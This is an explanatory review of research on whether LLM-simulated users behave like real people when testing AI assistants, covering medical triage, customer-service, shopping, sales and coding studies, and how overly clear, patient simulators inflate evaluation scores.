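The researchers collected the human data between August and October 2024, so all three assistants are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson said its current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the study, according to the blog Crooks and Liars (2026). That is easy to believe, but medical knowledge wasn't the main obstacle to naming a relevant condition. Newer assistants would have to get better at getting information from people and making the right answer stand out. Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results with users.

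Tests on written cases can't settle this. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 60 cases from a different study and asked how urgently the patient needed care. The models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time with the original exam-style prompts and 78.7% when the cases were rewritten in a patient's voice and the models could answer freely. The rewrites kept all the facts, so they tested the effect of wording and answer format, but not of missing information. On the four emergency cases, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care conditional on something the patient was supposed to check or report, but each test ended after one reply, so it couldn't show what the patient would have said.

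A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while physicians watched (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison group, and taking a history at a clinic is a different task from helping someone at home decide whether to go to one.

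### Better simulated patients

Developers know about the problems that Bean and colleagues ran into. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little diversity as the most common faults of simulated patients. Several 2026 projects try to make patients less forthcoming or less precise:

- In *ResidencyRL* (2026), simulated patients volunteer their main complaint but reveal their medical history and medications only if the assistant asks directly. A patient with little medical knowledge might mention a "little white heart pill" instead of the drug's name.
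- *MTDiag* (2026) has a fine-tuned simulator write the patient's messages, so that they are vague and incomplete in the way people's are.
- *VeriSim* (2026) adds adjustable communication noise to what the patient says. Human evaluators and an LLM judge then rate how realistic the patient is, using the same questionnaire.

Simulated patients need more than realistic messages to stand in for people, because an answer can sound human and still contain every symptom the assistant needs. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), participants identified simulated patients' answers less often than they would have by guessing. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) used an LLM judge to check simulated patients against their assigned medical profiles, and 96.6% of the medical details they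 expressed were accurate. This check catches invented symptoms but not omitted ones, and the people in Bean and colleagues' trial mostly went wrong by leaving symptoms out.

Two physicians also reviewed ten full conversations with a vaguer patient simulator for *Think Like a Doctor* (2026). They found the vagueness clinically plausible, but the simulated patients sometimes revealed symptoms abruptly late in the conversation or offered their own diagnosis. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with human actors rather than real patients, whose conversations are hard to obtain because of privacy rules. None of these checks shows whether an assistant would get the same results with laypeople on the same cases. They also focus mainly on what the patient says, while much of the failure in Bean and colleagues' trial came from what people did with the assistant's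 answer.

Repeating the comparison would require new human data, some of which may already exist. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registered trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compares people using an AI chatbot with people using ordinary internet search. The registered design doesn't include simulated patients, so researchers would still have to run them on the same cases.

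## Do simulated users make mistakes and leave things unclear as people do?

Simulated users mostly don't make mistakes or leave things unclear as people do, at least when an ordinary assistant model plays the user. Prompted simulators write longer and more polite messages than people, and they say more of what they want at the start. A newer model can make about as many grammatical mistakes as people when prompted to, but there is little evidence that simulators get confused about a task as people do.

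Users can be hard to understand for several reasons, and researchers have studied some of them much more than others:

- Their messages contain language errors, such as typos or broken grammar. These are easy to count, and researchers have counted them in real and simulated chats.
- They leave out information, for example by asking to return a lamp without giving the order number. Several studies have measured how soon users reveal what they want.
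- Their goal is ambiguous, or it changes during the conversation. Researchers have counted how often users hedge, but have rarely checked whether simulators change their minds as people do.
- They believe something false about the task, such as that both items came in one order when they came in two. Hardly anyone has compared people and simulators on this.

### Style, information and clarification on τ-bench

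Three of the behavioral dimensions that Zhou and colleagues compared bear on clarity. A program scores each one by matching words and patterns in the user's messages:

- Communication style covers features such as message length, the share of messages with three words or fewer, polite words, dashes, and bare acknowledgments like "ok".
- Information pattern covers the length of the opening message, the number of words and ID-like strings per message, and front-loading, which here means the share of all the user's words that come in the first two messages.
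- Clarification covers hedges such as "maybe", expressions of certainty, pushback, and questions to the assistant.

Each score is the average similarity, out of 100, across a dimension's features. The top row, which compares batches of people with each other, is the ceiling.

| | Style | Information | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 |
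| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39.4 | 74.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 |

Simulators differ from people most in style. Even the best of the 31 simulators, Qwen3-235B, is 27 points below the ceiling. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, a similarity of 7 out of 100. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages and people in 15%, a similarity of 48. Some style differences probably don't affect the assistant, such as the use of dashes, which appeared in 59% of GPT-5 mini's messages and under 2% of people's on a subset of 50 tasks.

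The information scores are higher, but the front-loading measure is crude because it counts words and ignores what they mean. It also depends on conversation length, since a user who finishes in three messages will have most of their words in the first two, regardless of what information they contain.

Small differences can change the clarification scores a lot because some of the features are very rare. In the same 50 tasks, people asked the assistant to clarify something in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5 mini never did, so its similarity on that feature was 0. If it had asked in 1.0% of its messages, its similarity would have been 89, and its clarification score, which covers five features, would have been almost 18 points higher. The hedging rates are more informative. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, even when its instructions were unambiguous.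 UserLM-8B hedged in 3.0% of messages and sounded certain in 10.6%, while people sounded certain in 1.0%.

A pair of conversations from Zhou and colleagues' paper shows how these differences can add up. Both customers want to return an air purifier that doesn't work well, and the assistant asks for a name, a zip code and, if possible, an order number. The person types only the name and zip code. The lookup fails, so when the assistant asks again, the person tries a user ID with the same zip code. Later, the assistant asks which order it is, and the person isn't sure. The return takes eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gives the name and zip code in a full sentence and adds that it doesn't remember the order number. The assistant finds the order immediately. GPT-4o then confirms the item, the order and the refund method in one message, says thank you, and finishes after three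 messages. Zhou and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, and the failed lookup may have been bad luck, since both customers had given the same two facts.

### What real chat logs add

People in a role-play study work from a script, which may make their messages more complete than a real customer's. Chat logs show how people write when they need help themselves. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, collected 1,000 real chatbot conversations in which a person sent at least four messages about one task. The tasks covered 16 domains, including job applications, travel and mental health. A model summarized each person's aim in fewer than 20 words, and seven simulators then pursued the same aims with GPT-4o mini as the assistant.

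| | Words per conversation | Reading grade | Grammar error rate | Difference in intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 11.4 | 9.2 | – |
| UserLM (fine-tuned) | 90 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 418 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 28.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with a tailored persona | 2,102 | 12.1 | 6.5 | 14.9% |

Message length is the clearest difference. Real users wrote about 21 words per message, GPT-4o mini about 60, and GPT-5.2 with a persona invented for the task about 300. The number of messages per conversation is less informative, because the simulators had to send between four and ten.

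The reading grade estimates how many years of schooling a text requires, so most simulators' writing was easier to read than people's. But the grade rises with sentence length, and people who leave out periods appear to write very long sentences. Some of the gap may come from missing punctuation rather than difficult language.

GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 made grammatical errors at less than a quarter of the human rate. GPT-5.2 made them slightly more often than people did, so language errors are probably the easiest human flaw to imitate. But GPT-5.2 still didn't write like a person, since it used more than four times as many words.

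The last column shows how differently simulators divide a task into requests from real users, measured as the share of intent labels that would have to change for the simulated mix to match the real one. Real users mostly looked up information or asked the chatbot to write something, while simulators more often wanted advice on method or an analysis. In job applications, for example, people asked the chatbot to write or revise a résumé, but GPT-4o mini asked how to improve one. A developer who tests with GPT-4o mini would learn more about the assistant's career advice than about how well it writes résumés.

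UserLM did best on intents, but it was trained on one of the two collections that the real conversations came from. It also used a much narrower vocabulary than real users. Liu, Yun and colleagues warn that the real conversations may not reflect how people use chatbots now. The people in them were also talking to other chatbots, which could account for some of the differences.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, measured front-loading in logs by splitting each task into pieces of information and recording which message first mentioned each piece. In conversations of up to six messages, real users' first messages covered 56% of the task on average, compared with 70% to 77% for GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two recent prompted simulators. Real users used 34 words for each piece of information, while the study's six prompted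 simulators used 77 to 190. In a real opening message from *MemoryForge* (2026), the user asks for a party invitation and gives the theme, place and time, but leaves tone and layout for later.

Role-play studies can detect information that users never mention, which logs miss. Gul and colleagues worked out each person's task from the logged conversation, so anything the person never mentioned isn't part of the task. By this measure, real users eventually conveyed 96% of what they wanted, but someone who forgot to mention a symptom would count as having told the chatbot everything. Bean and colleagues wrote the scenarios for their medical trial, so they could see what people left out. Measuring missing information therefore requires logs to study how people phrase and pace a request, and role-play to study what they never say.

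### Changing goals and false beliefs

Tests with changing goals usually script the change in advance. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), a simulator reveals a task piece by piece, and the test program inserts fixed messages that propose a change and then accept or reject it. This works well for checking whether an assistant keeps track of the current goal, but it can't show how often people change their minds, what prompts them, or whether they announce the change as clearly as the inserted messages do.

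There is even less evidence on false beliefs. Liu, Yun and colleagues had a model list what each user seemed to know and not know, then measured how similar the lists were for real and simulated users, but a confident mistake could end up on a list as knowledge. *KnowSim* (2026) gives its simulated users gaps in their knowledge, so that a novice starts out unaware of half the relevant ideas and struggling with another 30%. Gaps differ from false beliefs, though, because a person who knows nothing about return policies will ask about them, while one who is sure that every return is free may not think to ask. Seshadri and colleagues found misunderstanding among the user errors in failed human conversations on τ-bench, so leaving it out of a simulation could matter.

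### Why prompted simulators are so clear

Assistant models learn to give complete, polite and well-organized answers. When a developer asks one to simulate a user by being brief and a little vague, the request goes against most of that training. The model also has the full task description in its prompt for every message, so it must act as if it doesn't have details, such as an order number, that a real customer might have to look up in an old email.

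The full description can't be the only cause. The people in Zhou and colleagues' study could also see their instructions throughout the conversation, and they still front-loaded less than the simulators did. Liu, Yun and colleagues gave their simulators only a one-line aim, and the prompted simulators were still wordy. Training makes a difference even when the description stays the same. Gul and colleagues found that simulators fine-tuned on real users' messages didn't front-load excessively, although two of them had conveyed only 80% and 68% of the task by the end. Their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, was trained further with rewards for both natural messages and complete tasks. It conveyed 90% of the task while revealing information at a more human pace.

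Asking for human flaws in the prompt has had mixed results. The prompt that Liu, Yun and colleagues used already told the models that people make typos, avoid effort and split information across messages. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a longer list of human habits and tested it on 50 tasks:

| Share of messages (front-loading: share of words) | People | Standard prompt | Human-habits prompt |
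|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Front-loading | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Hedging | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Dashes | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

Politeness and front-loading moved about halfway to the human level. Hedging, which had been close to the human level, became twice as common as in people. The calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points, so the simulator predicted the assistant's success less accurately. This was a test of one prompt and one model, and another prompt might do better. But a developer can't assume that each human habit added to the prompt will make the test more accurate.

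### How much clear users inflate a search score

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, measured what this clarity does to a score. They studied conversational search, where a user asks a series of questions and a system retrieves passages of text for each one. The score was nDCG@5, which rewards a system for placing relevant passages near the top of its first five results. In its common form, it is

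DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 5

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

Here relᵢ is the relevance of the passage in position i. If only one passage is relevant, the system scores 1 for putting it first, 0.5 for putting it third, and 0 for leaving it out of the top five.

The researchers ran the same keyword search on people's messages and on simulated ones from the same points in the conversations. The 116 human messages from a 2024 test collection scored only 0.016 on average. The simulators' messages scored higher, as the table shows.

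| Source of the query | Words | Overestimate, 2024 | Overestimate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28 | +0.136 | +0.009 |
| Standard prompt, cut to human length | 11 | +0.071 | −0.042 |
| Prompt asking for short messages | 9 | +0.087 | −0.028 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 12 | +0.014 | +0.015 |

With the standard simulator, the search system seemed to score about 0.15. A developer who required at least 0.05 for release would have approved a system that almost always failed. Searches using people's messages returned nothing relevant 86% of the time, and in 57% of those cases the simulator's message returned something relevant. Making the simulator's messages shorter reduced the overestimate by less than half. People leave out what the conversation has already established, while even a terse simulator tends to choose words that work well in a search. Only the fine-tuned simulator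 had no detectable bias in 2024.

The +0.136 is not a general correction for search scores. On 41 messages from 2023, where people's queries worked somewhat better, no simulator had a detectable bias. The "real users" were the organizers of the test collection, who wrote the messages as examples of what users might ask. Plain keyword search is also unusually sensitive to missing context. When the researchers filled in that context on the full 2023 collection, the same kind of search improved from 0.088 to 0.225. An assistant that fills in context itself would probably lose less when a user is brief, so a clear simulator would inflate its score less.

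### Making simulated users less clear on purpose

*VeriSim* gives each simulated patient two of six kinds of communication noise: poor memory, limited health vocabulary, strong emotion, rambling, reluctance to admit stigmatized behavior, and fixed ideas from the internet. A patient with memory and vocabulary problems might say that the pain started "maybe last week" when the record lists Tuesday morning. A second step compares every medical claim with the patient's record and has the message rewritten if the patient has invented something. This check reduced the share of responses containing invented symptoms from 24.2% to 6.7%.

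Seven models played the doctor in 300 cases. Noise cut the accuracy of the best one, Qwen-2.5-72B, from 84.5% to 69.2%, and that of the weakest, Mistral-7B, from 58.0% to 33.5%. It also made conversations 34% to 55% longer. Today's strongest models are far more capable than these seven and may handle noise better. The size of the drop also depends on how much noise the designers chose to add. With one kind of noise instead of two, accuracy fell by 9.7 points. The results show that unclear patients can hurt accuracy, but they don't predict how much accuracy a clinic would lose, because nobody knows how often or how severely real patients have each problem.

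Other simulators control when the user reveals something. In VagueBench, the benchmark from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user makes an opening request and then gives a hidden detail only if the assistant's question matches it. This rule keeps the user from revealing everything at the start, but a user who never volunteers anything isn't realistic either. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations in China, checks whether the simulated client invents facts. It removes a fact from the client's notes and tests whether the client admits not knowing it.

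In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), Liu, He and colleagues built a simulated user that decides what to reveal based on how the chatbot behaves. It is the test user in *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that offer emotional support. Each simulated user has surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities to reveal. If the chatbot reflects a feeling accurately, the user may start to talk about feelings. The user reveals deep vulnerabilities only after the chatbot has kept reflecting feelings accurately and has responded well to a more personal disclosure. A judgmental reply or a lecture moves the user back a step, and a chatbot can't get the whole story just by asking many questions.

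To see whether these gates affected results, the researchers trained a second simulator without the notes that say which gate each item is behind. Some of the 12 chatbots moved by as many as three places in the ranking, compared with one place when the researchers reran the original simulator. When they replaced the trained simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1, no chatbot moved more than two places. But every score rose by 0.521 points, which a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed.

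These comparisons are between simulators, so they don't show which ranking or score is right for people. The evidence that people follow the gates is mixed. In real conversations, people tended to reveal deep material after a gate would have opened, but how far a chatbot got through the gates didn't reliably predict how much a person eventually revealed. Some people also confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, which the gates don't allow for.

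### Does injected noise resemble human error?

Simulated spelling mistakes can come fairly close to real ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a program that imitates how people mistype. Human judges found its typos more natural than random ones, but found the text less natural as the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a finding that about a quarter of the words in real text messages have nonstandard spelling, and treats changes to about 30% of a text as realistic. A developer with a few hundred real messages could instead measure the rate for their own users.

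Misunderstandings are harder to imitate than random typos because they affect more than one message. A customer who has the wrong order in mind will keep giving details from it and may reject the assistant's correct suggestion. People's mistakes also tend to occur together. Someone in a hurry may type badly, skip half of the assistant's reply and forget the order number. VeriSim sets each kind of noise independently, which makes each kind easy to study alone but may produce combinations that are rare in real patients.

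Asking people whether simulated errors look realistic can be misleading. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 simulated submissions for the work of real students. They also rated the simulated errors as more plausible than real ones (4.27 versus 3.78). Yet the model had mostly produced textbook mistakes, and two types of bug made up 68% of the total. Real students' errors were more varied and harder to explain. VeriSim's realism score of 4.05 out of 5 could be misleading in the same way, because it comes from one physician and one nurse who had no real patient conversations for comparison.

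VeriSim also deliberately rules out patients who misremember facts in their medical record. Its description of memory problems cites research in which patients recalled events that never happened, but its checker rejects a patient who claims to take a drug that isn't in the record. This restriction makes sense because if the patient could be wrong about the facts, a wrong diagnosis might not be the doctor model's fault. But doctors do meet patients who are wrong about their own medication, and the test leaves them out.

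## Do simulated users complain, reject and leave as people do?

Prompted simulators tend to stay polite and keep going when people would object or give up. Simulators built from real conversations react more like people, but they still don't end conversations when people do. Telling a simulator to be less patient can make it resist more, but there is little evidence that it then objects to the same things people would.

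A customer who asks a shop's AI assistant for a 1,000 ml bottle and is offered a 750 ml one can reject the offer ("not that one"), correct the error ("I said 1,000"), give the assistant a low rating afterwards, or close the chat. In a test, a rejection makes the assistant try something else, while a correction also gives it the information it needs. A low rating changes only the score, and an early exit ends the attempt. A simulator can get one of these reactions right and another wrong. For example, it might correct every mistake and still give top marks, or rate harshly but never leave.

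### Reactions to errors on τ-bench

Zhou and colleagues scored reactions to errors with the same 100-point similarity measure they used for style. They counted emotional words such as "annoyed", accusing words such as "unacceptable", and phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "let's try". Batches of people scored 93.5 when compared with each other. GPT-5.1 came close at 88.1, and GPT-4o reached 72.4. Qwen3-235B, which had the most human style of the 31 simulators, scored only 56.3.

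Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators change their approach without complaint where people object. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. In one airline task, the assistant pulls up a booking that isn't the customer's trip from New York to Chicago. The human customer says it's the wrong reservation, repeats this later, and refuses to confirm a change. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologizes, says it isn't sure which booking is right, and asks the assistant to add three bags to the wrong one anyway. The person had given a wrong booking number, though, so they were partly correcting their own mistake.

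The counts cover all of a user's messages, not just those that follow an error, so a simulator that expressed annoyance at random could score as well as one that expressed it in response to errors. The word "instead" also counts as a change of approach, so a participant's request for the same luggage set "just in red instead" would be included. The gap between simulators and people doesn't always run in the same direction. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini changed its approach in 8% of messages and people did so in 12%. There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o is too accommodating, but weaker evidence that simulators in general are.

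### Ratings and the automatic score

To compare ratings, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the participants' survey for the same conversations. Its answers were too generous about the experience:

- It overrated how human-like the assistant seemed by 1.11 points on a three-step scale. Since the scale runs from 0 to 2, that is 55% of its length.
- It overrated the assistant's overall performance by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5.
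- It overestimated people's willingness to use the assistant again by 0.83 points on a five-step scale.

GPT-5.1 rated task success slightly too strictly (by 0.15 points), so a developer can't fix its ratings by lowering them all.

τ-bench's automatic check doesn't capture people's views either. Participants judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. Of the conversations that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, so at most 67% were successes in their eyes. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also nearly the same whether a conversation had passed or failed.

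Part of the disagreement comes from requests that the shop's or airline's policy forbids. If the assistant correctly refuses, the conversation can pass even though the customer gets nothing. Of the conversations that participants put in this category, 81% passed. Customers also can't see the database, so they may report success after reading that an exchange has gone through, even if the assistant ordered the wrong version. For these reasons, neither measure can replace the other.

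### What happens when the assistant is deliberately bad?

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested reactions more directly by changing the assistant. In the study, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes through a chatbot, as if for themselves, and could stop whenever they liked. About 80% of the shopping tasks went to a good assistant and 20% to a bad one, and participants didn't know there were two. The bad assistant had instructions to subtly misread requests, ask tangential questions and offer irrelevant fun facts, and its product search was deliberately poor. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and marked how they had felt at each turn.

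Across 4,146 conversations, people reported satisfaction 38% of the time with the good assistant and 23% with the bad one. Frustration was higher with the bad assistant, at 16% compared with 6%. The share of people who found something they would consider buying was also 10.8% lower with the bad assistant, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The researchers then built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The prompted simulator had only written instructions, which allowed it to quit if it became too annoyed. The in-context simulator received the three most similar human conversations as examples before each message. The third was fine-tuned on human conversations. For the main test, the in-context and fine-tuned simulators learned only from conversations with the good assistant and were then tested on the bad one.

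Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a blog post also titled *ConvApparel*, report that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, while the other two became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more. The researchers show the rise in frustration only in a chart, but they published how far each simulator's behavior was from people's. Their measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

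D = max |Fₛ(x) − Fₚ(x)|

For rejections, Fₛ(x) is the share of simulated conversations with at most x rejections, and Fₚ(x) is the same share for people. D is the largest gap between the two shares, so 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. The last column compares two random groups of people who used the good assistant, which shows roughly how large D can be by chance.

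| Distance from people | Prompted | In-context | Fine-tuned | People and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 | 0.029 |
| Criticizing a product | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.033 |

Both simulators that learned from human conversations were closer to people than the prompted one on every row. But the last row shows that none of the three ended conversations when people did. Even with the fine-tuned simulator, the share of conversations that had finished by a certain length differed from the human share by 44 percentage points.

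This is a stronger test than similarity because it measures whether behavior changes for a reason:

reaction = rate with the bad assistant − rate with the good assistant

People's reaction was a 10-point increase in frustration. A simulator that expressed frustration in a random 6% of its messages would exactly match the frustration rate of people who used the good assistant, but its reaction would be zero, and a developer would conclude that the two assistants were equally frustrating. Developers mostly use simulators on assistants that no real user has tried yet, so they need the simulator to react correctly to behavior that wasn't in its training data.

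This test has limits. The bad assistant was bad in only one way, and two versions of a real product usually differ much less than these two assistants did. Participants also knew they were using an experimental prototype that might perform poorly, which could have made them more forgiving. The distances can also be odd. On acceptance and conversation length, the fine-tuned simulator trained on data from both assistants was further from people than the one trained without the bad assistant's data.

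Frustration was also measured differently in simulated users and in people. An LLM judge estimated the simulated users' frustration from the text, while people reported what they had felt. When the judge rated human conversations, its ratings correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own (0.17). Human outsiders did no better (0.12), although their ratings agreed fairly well with the judge's (0.49). People apparently don't express much of their frustration, so a simulator could complain exactly as often as they do and still give a wrong idea of how satisfied they are.

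### Shoppers who leave without buying

In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models the pages and actions of a real Amazon session up to some point and asked for the next action. One option was closing the browser window, so this tests leaving directly, although the shoppers were using a website and not talking to an assistant. The dataset had 31,865 sessions with 230,965 actions. Shoppers made a purchase in 4,432 sessions (13.9%) and left without buying in the other 27,433.

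The best model without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1, got the exact next action right 11.9% of the time. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, got 17.3% after fine-tuning on real sessions. Matching the exact action is a strict standard, since even the same person might not click on the same product twice. The models also worked from page text, without the photos that shoppers see.

Prompted models often kept shopping or bought something when the real shopper had left. People also rejected search results by searching again. For example, one person searched for "disney gift", then for "disney gift card". The fine-tuned model predicted the second search, but Anthropic's Claude clicked on a product from the first set of results.

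To score the end of a session, Lu and colleagues used F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted purchases that really happened) and recall (the share of real purchases that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DeepSeek-R1, the best prompted model, had an F1 of 20%, and the best fine-tuned models had 34%. If the test sessions had the same mix of outcomes as the full dataset, always predicting a purchase would give an F1 of 24% (13.9% precision and 100% recall), so DeepSeek-R1 did no better than that rule. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

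Chen studied how people talk before they decide, using chats between a sales agent and parents who were customers of a Chinese matchmaking service and wanted a match for their child. At three points in each of 374 chats, a simulator received the real conversation so far and wrote the parent's next message. A language model then rated the real and the simulated message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

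Simulated messages were on average 0.40 steps more interested than real ones for parents who never paid, but only 0.09 steps more interested for parents who did. Chen calls this the disengagement deficit. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones seemed to be weighing a purchase. Where one real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The simulation matched paying parents less closely than the 0.09 average suggests, since 46.6% of their simulated messages seemed to be weighing a purchase, compared with 33.7% of their real ones.

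The error also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45% of real messages and 75% of simulated ones showed a parent weighing a purchase. After a neutral question, the shares were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who used simulated parents to compare a pushy agent with a gentler one would therefore overestimate how well pushing works.

Chen's test covers only points where the real parent wrote another message, and the simulator had to write one too. Despite the paper's title, the test therefore doesn't measure whether simulated customers walk away. Lu and colleagues' sessions are better evidence about leaving.

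### Developers who reject an assistant's code

Programmers often push back on AI assistants' work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers working on public code. In sessions with Claude Code, developers pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting the assistant, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. They also interrupted it in 4.5% of turns. These developers chose to share their sessions, and a language model labeled the pushback, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

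Developers sometimes reject code without saying so in the conversation. Only 59.4% of the assistants' code ended up in the developers' saved changes, and developers deleted most of the rest without using it. They may also reject code for reasons unrelated to whether it runs. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a study of 306 rejected fixes, the most common problem was relevance, ahead of poor implementation.

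Simulated developers have fewer ways to object than real ones. The one in *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions, can't interrupt the assistant or edit files. Simulated complaints can also be too helpful. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), the real user complains that the screen isn't updating, while the simulated user finds the bug and tells the assistant how to fix it. That simulator put code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did.

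Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested whether simulated developers object to the right things. They took 89 real sessions in which the developer had pushed back at least once. They then had Claude Code redo the work under two sets of instructions, one to repeat the actions that the developer had disliked and one to avoid them. A simulator that reacts like the developer should make things harder for the assistant that repeats them. The score for each run was

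score = share of goals met × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

where both message counts leave out the opening request. If the assistant meets 80% of the goals, and the simulated user needs seven further messages where the real one needed five, the score is 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.60. The win rate below is how often the assistant that avoided the disliked actions scored higher, with ties counting as half. A simulator that can't tell the two assistants apart would give 50%.

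| Simulator design | Similarity to real replies (0–100) | Win rate | Runs with a passive reply | Runs with an extra request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of goals | 26.3 | 55.1% | 2% | 64% |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 50.6% | 3% | 70% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 55.6% | 96% | 45% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 66.3% | 6% | 52% |

A simulated developer can reply passively where the real one stepped in, or request work the real one never wanted. Only SWE-WhatIf's win rate was significantly above 50%. Its simulator represents what the developer wanted and the conditions under which they objected, so it can complain about an early commit only if the assistant commits early. SWE-Together's simulator works from the developer's recorded messages. Its replies were almost as similar to the real ones as SWE-WhatIf's, but when the assistant did something new, it had no suitable message and mostly told the assistant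 to continue. As with the shopping simulators, similarity was a poor guide to how a simulator would react to a different assistant.

Nobody knows what the win rate would be with real developers, because none of them worked with both assistants. Kim and colleagues also designed both the test and the winning simulator. The test doesn't show whether a simulated developer would approve work that a tester had broken on purpose.

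An earlier comparison looks more favorable to simulated developers but leaves out the most informative cases. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that 89% of simulated follow-up messages at least partly matched the real developer's. This figure covers only the 171 of 210 cases in which both said something substantive, so it excludes any case in which one objected and the other stayed silent.

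### Can instructions make a simulator harsher?

The obvious reply to all this is that developers should tell simulated users to be less patient. Chen tried it, with a prompt that allowed the simulator to be uninterested, curt or impatient:

| Average error on the 0–4 interest scale | Parents who didn't buy | Parents who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Prompt allowing disinterest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

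The overall error shrank from +0.24 to −0.04. But the simulator now showed too little interest when simulating parents who bought, and the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that the simulator learned to act uninterested but did not learn which parents it should do this for.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because even a perfect simulator would show such a gap. Suppose ten parents have had identical conversations so far. Five now say they're busy and never buy (0 on the scale), and five start weighing the price and later pay (3 on the scale). Nothing in the conversations so far distinguishes the two groups, so the best a simulator can do is produce each reply half the time, for an average of 1.5. It would then appear 1.5 steps too interested for the first five and 1.5 steps too reluctant for the others. The results with the new prompt fit this pattern,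 since they were slightly too high for one group and slightly too low for the other. Chen's result is good evidence that an instruction can correct the average amount of resistance, but it doesn't show whether simulated users resist in the same situations as real ones.

Tests that change the assistant's behavior answer that question better, and their results are less encouraging. Meshi and colleagues told their prompted simulator that it could quit and that its mood would probably worsen if it made no progress, but it stayed patient with the bad assistant. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) based its simulated developer on the "expert nitpicker", the most common type of user in the SWE-chat sessions. Kim and colleagues' adapted version of this simulator asked for unwanted extra work in 70% of runs, but its demands didn't single out the assistant that kept doing what the developer disliked. Its win rate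 was 50.6%, about what chance would give.

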